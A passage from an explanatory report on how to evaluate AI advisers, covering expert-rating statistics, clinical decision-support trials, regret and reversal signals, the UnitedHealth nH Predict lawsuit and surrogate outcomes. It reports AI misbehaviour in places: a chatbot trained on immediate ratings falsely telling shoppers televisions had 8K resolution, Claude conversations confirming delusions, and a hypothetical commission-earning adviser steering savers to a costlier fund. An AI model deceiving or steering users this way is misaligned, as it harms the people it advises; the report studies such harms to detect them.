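s₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose all three experts do better than guessing, and experts 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. Then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and expert 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for expert 2 and 70% for expert 3.

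Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate the tests' error rates without knowing the true diagnoses, if researchers apply both tests to two groups with different rates of disease. The same approach works for two experts and two sets of conversations. The six unknowns are each expert's sensitivity and specificity and the rate of misleading conversations in each set. Each set provides three independent proportions, which makes six equations. But each expert must be as accurate on one set as on the other. If the chatbot misleads people more subtly in one set, the experts will miss more cases there and the estimates will be wrong.

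These basic models fail badly when experts share errors. Suppose expert 1 is right 90% of the time. Experts 2 and 3, who trained at the same bank, make identical mistakes and are right 70% of the time. Experts 2 and 3 then always agree, and expert 1 agrees with each of them 66% of the time. From these agreement rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for experts 2 and 3 and only 66% for expert 1. Adding more conversations would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

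Some statistical models allow for errors that experts share, but two or three experts rarely provide enough data to fit these models without further assumptions. It's safer to include some cases with known answers among those the experts review. If two experts misjudge the same known cases, researchers can see the shared errors directly.

### Better ratings at Penda Health

Researchers can also compare experts' ratings with what happened to people afterwards. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) did this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, checks their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning but can ignore its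 advice.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool or the study, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues measured agreement on the 1,387 visits that had two raters, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows different visits to have different raters.

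| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Kappa for whether there was an error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 13% | 0.22 |

The reductions are for the main study period, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. They amount to one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14 visits.

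Patients reported no clear benefit. Staff phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. Patients in the two groups were also about equally likely to visit another clinic or a pharmacist.

The low kappas don't explain the gap between the ratings and the patients' reports. Random errors by raters affect both groups and usually make a real difference look smaller. A shared preference for thorough notes would be a more serious problem, because a physician who sees only the record may mistake better writing for better care. By the end of the study, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. When two OpenAI models did the same rating task, their ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and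 22%, larger than the physicians' ratings showed. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because AI Consult also used a language model to assess the notes.

The patients' reports are weak evidence too. Over 60% of patients didn't give one, and few of those who did were still ill. Patients may also be happy with bad treatment. Those who received medicine that a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there or at Penda.

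Later in 2025, a trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the AI group's records more highly, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group.

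The ratings improved twice without clear evidence that patients did better. The experts may still have been right, because the trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest reduction, and some better decisions may help patients only after 14 days.

### Judging from the file and meeting the patient

The Nigerian study allows a more direct check on experts who see only the record. Health workers at two clinics saw each patient, wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from the model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient, wrote a separate plan, provided the treatment and later rated the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback. Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of these patients, using only the written notes.

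For those 59 patients, the academic doctors found errors in fewer of the revised plans than the originals, a difference of 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the patients found a difference of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academic doctors also judged the revised plan less harmful more often than the original, by 25 points, while the examining physicians leaned slightly towards the original. Among all 450 patients in the main analysis, the examining physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's feedback reduced this by only about 1 point.

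Much of the disagreement seemed to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model suggested. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the drugs. The laboratory evidence for the model was mixed. After its feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more disease. The 59 patients weren't typical, since Abaluck and colleagues chose them because the physicians had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large change between the original and revised plans.

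Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?*, varied only what the rater knew. They collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rater scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users whose profiles people with professional experience in those fields had written. These are the average scores across the three models:

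| What the rater knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability user | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability user | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 is safe and 3 is somewhat unsafe. In one example, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the answer recommends a moderate calorie deficit. The advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

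People may mention such facts when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to the questions. The models' answers became safer for highly vulnerable users, but the scores with and without the full profile still differed by about 1 point.

The rater in this study was o3, an OpenAI model, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human experts' scores, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is plausible. Context also seemed to matter in the HealthBench data. The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when nothing was uncertain. Disagreement did not increase when the medicine itself was uncertain. Still, this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fuller files would help but wouldn't make experts unanimous.

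Experts reviewing the pension chatbot's advice need to know about a saver's debts, her health and who depends on her, including things she never told the chatbot. They should judge separately whether the choice suited her and whether the chatbot handled the conversation well given what it knew. A chatbot that never asked about her debts might fail on both, while one that asked and got a false answer would fail only on the first.

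### How experts can miss exploitation

A specialist may have the same weakness that the adviser exploits. In the crisis-line experiment, clinicians followed a biased model's instruction to call the police, just as non-experts did. Specialists can also share an adviser's commercial habits. The Boston advisers who pushed expensive funds would probably have approved of much of the pension adviser's advice. To reduce these risks, researchers can recruit experts from different professions who earn nothing from selling funds, and plant cases in which the suspected bias leads to a known wrong answer. They can also rewrite the adviser's claims in neutral wording before experts read them. The crisis-line results offer some support for neutral wording, since plain risk flags had little effect on clinicians.

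Experts may also find the chatbot's arguments as persuasive as the saver did. The analysts in Anthropic's trial often adopted their agent's preferences and then repeated its reasons as their own. Experts can guard against this by writing down which fund they would recommend before they read the conversation. The physicians in Nigeria wrote their own care plans first, and they were less impressed by the AI-assisted plans than the academic doctors were. But they had also met the patients, so the study can't show which difference mattered. The re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed provides only mixed evidence that recording a judgment first helps.

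Knowing how a decision turned out can distort an expert's view of whether it was sensible. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists accounts of cases in which a patient had been injured, and changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. This experiment gives good reason to think that removing from the file everything that happened after the decision would remedy the problem. For the pension adviser, that includes the later returns of both funds.

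Experts may assess whether the answer is sound without noticing that the AI steered the person towards it, and this is the hardest failure to fix. If Fund B is a defensible choice for a particular saver, a specialist will approve it, and may approve every other saver's choice for the same reason. Asking experts or model judges to look for manipulative cues helps only if the steering involves cues they can recognise. A chatbot that accurately describes Fund B and says little about Fund A may show none.

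Researchers can look for steering across many savers instead. Before experts learn what anyone chose, they identify the savers for whom either fund would be acceptable. Suppose a randomised trial has 60 such savers in the advised arm and 60 in the unadvised arm, and 48 of the advised savers choose Fund B compared with 27 of the unadvised savers. Experts would accept each of these choices, yet the chatbot raised Fund B's share by 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 19 to 51). Experts could then estimate how much the higher fee cost those savers and whether they got anything in return.

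Experts can also compare the chatbot's conversations with the same saver before and after researchers swap the commission between the funds. Without being told which conversation came first, they identify the fund the chatbot favoured and what it left out. An omission that looks harmless in one conversation is easier to notice when the other includes the missing fact. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In Anthropic's trial, a reviewer could have approved the agent's advice case by case, and only the comparison between analysts revealed its influence.

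## Reversals, regret and second opinions as early signs

Experts who judge one case at a time can miss an adviser's steering, but savers sometimes have second thoughts. They cancel, switch funds, say they wish they had chosen differently, or ask someone else to check the decision. These signs appear within days or months, long before anyone knows how a pension turned out, but they are easy to misread because people also abandon good decisions and defend bad ones.

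### Recording the signals

A reversal is a cancellation or a switch to another option within a period that researchers set in advance, such as 30 days. They should record the date, what the person chose instead, her reason, and whether her circumstances had changed. A short period may end before she sees the fee on her first statement, while a long one will include reversals caused by job loss or divorce. If leaving a fund takes five forms, a low cancellation rate is weak evidence that savers are happy with it.

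Regret is the wish to have chosen differently, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Brehaut and colleagues' Decision Regret Scale (2003), designed for medical decisions, asks people how far they agree with five statements, for example that the decision was wise or that it did them harm. Researchers score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 for the most regret, and convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

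regret = 25 × (average score − 1)

A saver who averages 2 has a regret score of 25.

People can answer better if they first see what they are judging. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) suggest showing users a summary of what a recommendation system gave them over the past month, letting them reflect, and then asking how well it matched their goals. Savers who use the pension adviser could see a summary of its advice, the fee and the commission.

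The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that a second opinion or an appeal changes. The most important thing to record is how each case came to be reviewed, because the cases people bring forward are rarely typical.

### People also reverse unadvised decisions

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 savers to use the pension adviser or choose alone, and count cancellations within 30 days:

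| | Advised | Not advised |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Fund B, then cancelled | 70 of 580 | 24 of 400 |
| Chose Fund A, then cancelled | 21 of 420 | 30 of 600 |
| All cancellations | 91 of 1,000 | 54 of 1,000 |

The advice appears to have raised cancellations by 3.7 percentage points relative to the second column (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 6.0). Without that comparison, readers might find the 9.1% cancellation rate among advised savers alarming or reassuring, depending on what they expected.

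Among people who chose Fund B, 12% cancelled with advice and 6% without. These two groups are not directly comparable, because the advised one includes savers who would otherwise have chosen Fund A. Suppose the adviser moved 180 people from A to B and nobody the other way, and those who would have chosen B anyway cancelled at the usual 6%. Then the 180 account for 46 cancellations, a rate of about 26%.

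Some of the 46 may have felt tricked, but others may have been close to undecided, and such people reverse more often no matter what persuaded them. A third group that reads the same facts in plain wording would help separate these explanations, because plain wording also persuades undecided people. If far fewer people in that group cancel, the adviser's presentation is the more likely cause.

A reversal is more informative when the person has just learned something relevant, as when researchers in the sponsored-book experiment told readers which books were sponsored. Savers who never discover the commission don't have that reason to reconsider.

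### Regret and continued belief on Claude.ai

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or her value judgments or actions don't fit her own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could cause it.

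A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type of distortion. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
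| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The exact rates are therefore uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues say their estimates are not highly precise.

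They also looked for evidence within each conversation that the distortion had actually happened, and found it for actions in 0.018% of conversations. Typically, people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached, and then regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

Evidence of distorted beliefs was more common, at 0.048%. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and appeared to act on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Most of these users kept believing and expressed no regret. A researcher searching only for regret would have missed this more common harm.

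Going by the published rates, signs of actual harm appeared in about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and in about 2% of those with the same potential to distort actions. The true shares are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. They detected no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample, but that may only be because people rarely notice or mention it.

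The study has no comparison group. People also regret messages they write themselves, and Claude may have talked other users out of worse ones. The 0.018% therefore measures regretted actions that involved Claude, and we can't tell how many of them Claude caused.

Users' approval was a worse guide than regret. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types of distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, but stayed above average when the user had adopted false beliefs.

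Part of that fall comes from the method, which counted expressions of regret as a sign of distorted action. People who rate conversations are also unlikely to be typical users. Even so, an operator who looked only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have counted some of the most worrying conversations as successes.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Approval can mislead because people give it before they see the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of training a chatbot on such early ratings. They trained two versions of Llama 3 to advise shoppers simulated by a larger Llama model. One version learned from ratings the shoppers gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out more about what they had bought.

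The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the two versions. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop hid the products' features, so participants had to ask the chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

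| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the consequences | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

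The first ratings were almost the same for the two chatbots. For the version trained on immediate ratings, they also had no detectable correlation with the value of people's decisions. Returns differed clearly between the two versions, and random assignment makes it unlikely that this was because one group contained fussier shoppers.

Much of the harm here was deception. In one example from a related model, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. An adviser that exploits people with true statements might not produce such a sharp drop, because there may be no single fact that reveals the exploitation.

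Savers have to wait decades to learn how a fund turned out, while shoppers can learn about a television in minutes. Liang and colleagues propose showing the person giving the rating a simulation of the consequences. They argue mathematically that if the simulation doesn't depend on what the adviser said, the adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes. For the pension adviser, researchers could show a saver that Fund B's higher fee would leave her with about 30% less after thirty years, and then ask whether she regrets choosing it. This works only as well as the forecast, and long-term outcomes are hard to predict.

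### Regret depends on more than the decision

People can report more regret after the same advice just because it appears to come from a different source. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) asked people to pick useful variables from an unfamiliar dataset for a business report. Participants could request up to ten suggestions, and the full set always contained seven relevant variables and three irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the suggestions came from an AI, a human expert or a group of analysts, or to be given no source.

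Afterwards, participants rated how much they regretted relying on the guidance, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a lot):

| Stated source | Median regret | Median reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| No source | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Human expert | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Group of analysts | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Participants answered straight after the task, so they weren't reacting to how their choices had turned out. They may have felt that using an AI reflected badly on them, or they may have regretted it more because they had relied on it more. The study had only 87 participants in five groups of 17 or 18, one of which got no guidance, and its preregistered hypotheses did not concern regret. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to blame a chatbot's advice when people report more regret after using it than after consulting a human adviser. Comparing two versions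 of the same chatbot, under the same label, is fairer.

Luck affects regret as well. The anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. The same bias may make a saver regret a cheap, sensible fund the week after a market crash. Researchers should question advised and unadvised savers on the same day, before showing them recent returns.

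Self-justification, the tendency to think better of an option because one has chosen it, also hides regret. In an experiment by Jack Brehm (1956), women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them again. The second time, they rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out that some of this shift would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because the choice reveals a preference that the first rating measured imperfectly. The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested, but it would tend to lower regret in everyone who chose for themselves.

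People may defend a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of these swaps, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

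Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about moral issues, and 69% of people accepted at least one of two altered statements. Savers might notice more than people choosing between strangers' faces, because a pension matters much more, but a saver's fluent explanation of why she is glad she chose Fund B is still weak evidence that the adviser treated her well.

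### What a changed second opinion means

Second opinions depend less on the saver's own feelings. But the person giving one may have different information, and "changed" can mean anything from a small refinement to a complete reversal.

In *Extent of Diagnostic Agreement Among Medical Referrals*, Van Such and colleagues (2017) compared the original and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The final diagnosis matched the original for 12% of patients, refined it for 66%, and was distinctly different for 21%.

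One could report an overturn rate of 21% or 88% from these figures. The 21% seems closer to what most people mean by a mistake, since the 88% includes cases where "probable arthritis" became a named type of arthritis, and those diagnoses don't contradict each other. Even the 21% isn't a misdiagnosis rate for ordinary patients, because clinicians tend to refer the cases that puzzle them. The patients' illnesses may also have developed further by the time the clinic saw them. Finally, the study treated the clinic's final diagnosis as correct, and that could be wrong too.

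For the pension adviser, researchers should decide beforehand what counts as an overturned decision. They might count a move from Fund B to Fund A but not a small change in monthly contributions.

### The alleged 90% error rate of nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, has made one overturn rate famous. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the disputed tool, nH Predict, predicts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing her with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

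The complaint alleges that about 90% of these denials were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the AI's overall error rate, though many posts online have presented it as one. Both figures remain allegations. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

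The case is still at an early stage, although the families filed it in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes it as a putative class action, meaning the plaintiffs want to represent a larger group but the court has not yet approved this. In February 2025 the judge let part of the case continue, according to Law360. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the remaining claims concern whether the insurer kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court could settle that question without deciding how many denials were wrong.

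On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, Becker's reported. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and seeking class approval. In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

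### How little appeals reveal about the other decisions

Suppose the alleged figures are exactly right, every overturned denial was a mistake, and every denial that survived an appeal was correct. Out of 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (180 denials), if the unchecked denials were all correct, to 99.98% (99,980 denials), if they were all wrong.

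More generally, if people appeal a share a of decisions and win a share q of the appeals, the overall error rate e lies within these bounds:

aq ≤ e ≤ aq + (1 − a)

The gap between the bounds is always 1 − a, the share that nobody reviewed. More precise measurement of q doesn't narrow it.

HEALTH CARE un-covered also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of America's public insurance for older people. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests to approve care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those. At 80%, the bounds on the share of denials that were mistaken run from about 10% to 98%. Even the lower bound implies some 300,000 mistaken denials. The appeal rate is about sixty times the 0.2% in the lawsuit, so the two figures may measure different things.

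The bounds tighten if we assume that unappealed denials are no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones. In the nH Predict example, this lowers the upper bound from 99.98% to 90%. The assumption is plausible because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal, but it could fail if the frailest patients are both the most likely to be wrongly denied and the least able to appeal.

Appeals also reveal only wrongful denials, because patients don't appeal when an insurer pays for care they didn't need. And some reversals don't correct a mistake but happen because the patient has sent new documents or the insurer has decided that a dispute would cost more than the care.

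### Reviewing a random sample

The remedy is to review some of the decisions that nobody challenged, chosen at random. Suppose independent doctors examine 400 of the 99,800 unappealed denials and find 60 of them wrong, or 15%. The error rate across all denials is then

0.002 × 90% + 0.998 × 15% ≈ 15%

with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%. Reviewing 400 files has reduced a range of nearly 100 percentage points to about seven. A random sample of approvals would show how often the insurer errs the other way.

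The sample must stay random. If the doctors can't get records for 40 of the 400 patients, the decisions about those 40 could all be right or all wrong, which adds ten percentage points to the range. The doctors will make mistakes too, so they should follow a fixed procedure like the one for expert panels and not know what the insurer decided.

Researchers can combine random review with the early signs by sampling more heavily where the signs are worst. Suppose 10,000 savers choose Fund B on the pension adviser's recommendation, and 600 of them cancel. Specialists review a random 200 from those who cancelled and a random 200 from those who stayed:

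| Savers | Number | Unsuitable in the sample | Estimated total unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 600 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 |
| Stayed | 9,400 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 940 |

About 12% of the choices were unsuitable. Cancelling is a useful warning, since a saver who cancelled was five times as likely to have made an unsuitable choice as one who stayed. But savers who stayed made over three-quarters of the unsuitable choices, so an operator that compensated only those who cancelled would miss most of the harm.

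### Finding where to look and comparing versions

Early signs are most useful for choosing which conversations to give an expensive review. On Claude.ai, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users seemed vulnerable or dependent on the AI. Researchers with money for 1,000 reviews would learn more by choosing many of the conversations from those groups, then weighting the results as in the pension example. For the pension adviser, a cluster of cancellations soon after the first fee statement would be a reason to review how the chatbot explains fees.

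The signs can also help compare versions of an adviser, if the versions serve similar people. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards riskier topics couldn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also went up within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the data can't show whether those models were worse, because the rise was gradual and the people giving ratings may have changed. More of them may have been vulnerable, or willing to say that they were.

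An operator can avoid this uncertainty by randomly assigning savers to the old or the new version during the same weeks. Cancellations are easy to count, so the groups can be very large. With 50,000 savers on each version, an increase in cancellations from 6.0% on the old version to 6.5% on the new would have a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Most misled savers never cancel, but the comparison still works if the share who do is similar for both versions.

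A new version can break that condition by changing how savers feel about their choice. If it congratulates them on choosing Fund B, fewer may cancel even though the choice suits them no better. Researchers should also review a few hundred randomly chosen decisions from each version. If cancellations fall but the reviewers find as many unsuitable choices as before, the new version is probably more reassuring without giving better advice.

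## Using early outcomes in place of late ones

A saver who never cancels and never regrets her choice may still retire poorer than she would have without the pension adviser. Researchers who can't wait thirty years can use a proxy outcome, an early measurement that takes the place of a later one, such as the share of her salary she is saving one year after the advice. If they have tested how the proxy is linked to the late outcome, they call it a surrogate.

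### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have many irregular heartbeats. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave patients one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed their irregular heartbeats. Only the 1,727 patients for whom it did went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 7.7% of those on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. The researchers stopped the part of the trial testing those two drugs. In the final count, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26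 of 743 on a placebo, about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The drugs had reduced irregular beats, the proxy, in every patient who entered the main trial. Irregular beats may have been partly a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, which could explain why suppressing them didn't help. Since deaths rose, the drugs must also have done harm that a count of irregular beats didn't capture.

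### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, explains his aim: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition is that, given the early measure, the late outcome no longer depends on the treatment. If W is the treatment, S the early measure and Y the late outcome, the condition is

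P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

which statisticians also write as Y ⊥ W | S. For the pension adviser, it means that among people who save 9% of their salary after a year, those who had advice should retire with the same range of wealth as those who didn't. Researchers usually compare people who also share other features, such as age, that were fixed before the advice.

Prentice's other requirements are that the treatment affects both the early measure and the late outcome, and that the two are related. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another. A savings rate might therefore be a good surrogate for judging a pension leaflet but a bad one for judging a chatbot that earns commission.

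The main condition is that the early measure must capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome, which is hard to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard." When the condition isn't met, a treatment can improve the early measure but worsen the late outcome, even though people with better early measures generally do better later, a problem known as the surrogate paradox.

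This can also happen without a harmful side effect, when the proxy and the outcome share a cause. For example, careful people tend to save more and to look for low fees, so old data may make saving look more valuable than it is. An adviser can raise someone's savings rate without making her careful. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's criteria don't account for shared causes, so meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a causal link.

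The paradox can also arise because the treatment affects people differently. Suppose the adviser leads 70 out of 100 savers to pay in £500 more a year and the other 30 to pay in £500 less. Average saving rises by £200 a year. But if the 70 borrowed the extra money on credit cards and gained nothing overall, average wealth falls because the other 30 saved less.

### Predicting the late outcome from several early ones

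One early measure rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method has three steps:

1. In old data that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, fit an equation that predicts the late outcome from the early measures.
2. Use the equation to predict the late outcome of each person in a new experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction in the treated and untreated arms.

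In the simplest version, the estimated effect on the late outcome is

γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

where each γ is the weight that the old data give to that early measure.

The method needs random assignment, or something close to it, in the new experiment, and Prentice's condition must hold for the early measures taken together. It also needs comparability, which means that people with the same early measures have the same late outcomes in the old data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues show that these assumptions can't be tested when the old data don't record the treatment and the new experiment doesn't yet have late outcomes. Researchers testing a new adviser will usually be in that position.

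Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job programme from the 1980s whose nine-year results were already known. In Riverside County, 4,405 welfare recipients had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers tried to estimate this effect from Riverside's early results, using data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment and earnings predict later employment.

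| Early data used | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect faded over time, so assuming that the 18-month effect would last would have produced an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The index came close, which is encouraging, especially since Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites put more weight on training. But the nine-year average includes the first 18 months, which makes it somewhat easier to predict, and the researchers could see which version of the index matched the answer. Someone who had stopped at nine months would have underestimated the effect by a third.

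### How the adviser passes the test and loses the money

Suppose researchers use old records of savers who all held low-fee funds to predict wealth at retirement from the savings rate after one year. They then run a trial of the pension adviser in which everyone earns £40,000 a year and is thirty years from retirement. Unadvised savers put 8% of their salary in Fund A, which charges 0.2% a year. The adviser persuades people to save 9%, but in Fund B, which charges 1.4%.

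If both funds earn 5% before fees, savers receive 4.8% in Fund A and 3.6% in Fund B. Someone who pays in an amount C at the end of each year and earns r will have

C × [(1 + r)³⁰ − 1] / r

after thirty years. Each pound saved yearly becomes £64.20 in Fund A and £52.48 in Fund B.

| | Saved each year | Wealth predicted by the index | Actual wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not advised | £3,200 | £205,400 | £205,400 |
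| Advised | £3,600 | £231,100 | £188,900 |
| Difference | +£400 | +£25,700 | −£16,500 |

The index predicts a gain of £25,700, but the actual result is a loss of £16,500. The advised saver has also paid in £12,000 more over the thirty years. She would have had to save about 9.8% of her salary to make up for Fund B's fee.

Prentice's condition fails here because the advice affects wealth through the choice of fund as well as through the savings rate. Waiting longer wouldn't help much, because the advised saver's balance stays ahead for about the first 19 years. Her larger contributions outweigh the fees until the fees have had time to compound. In a ten-year study of people's actual pension balances, the adviser would still appear to have made them richer.

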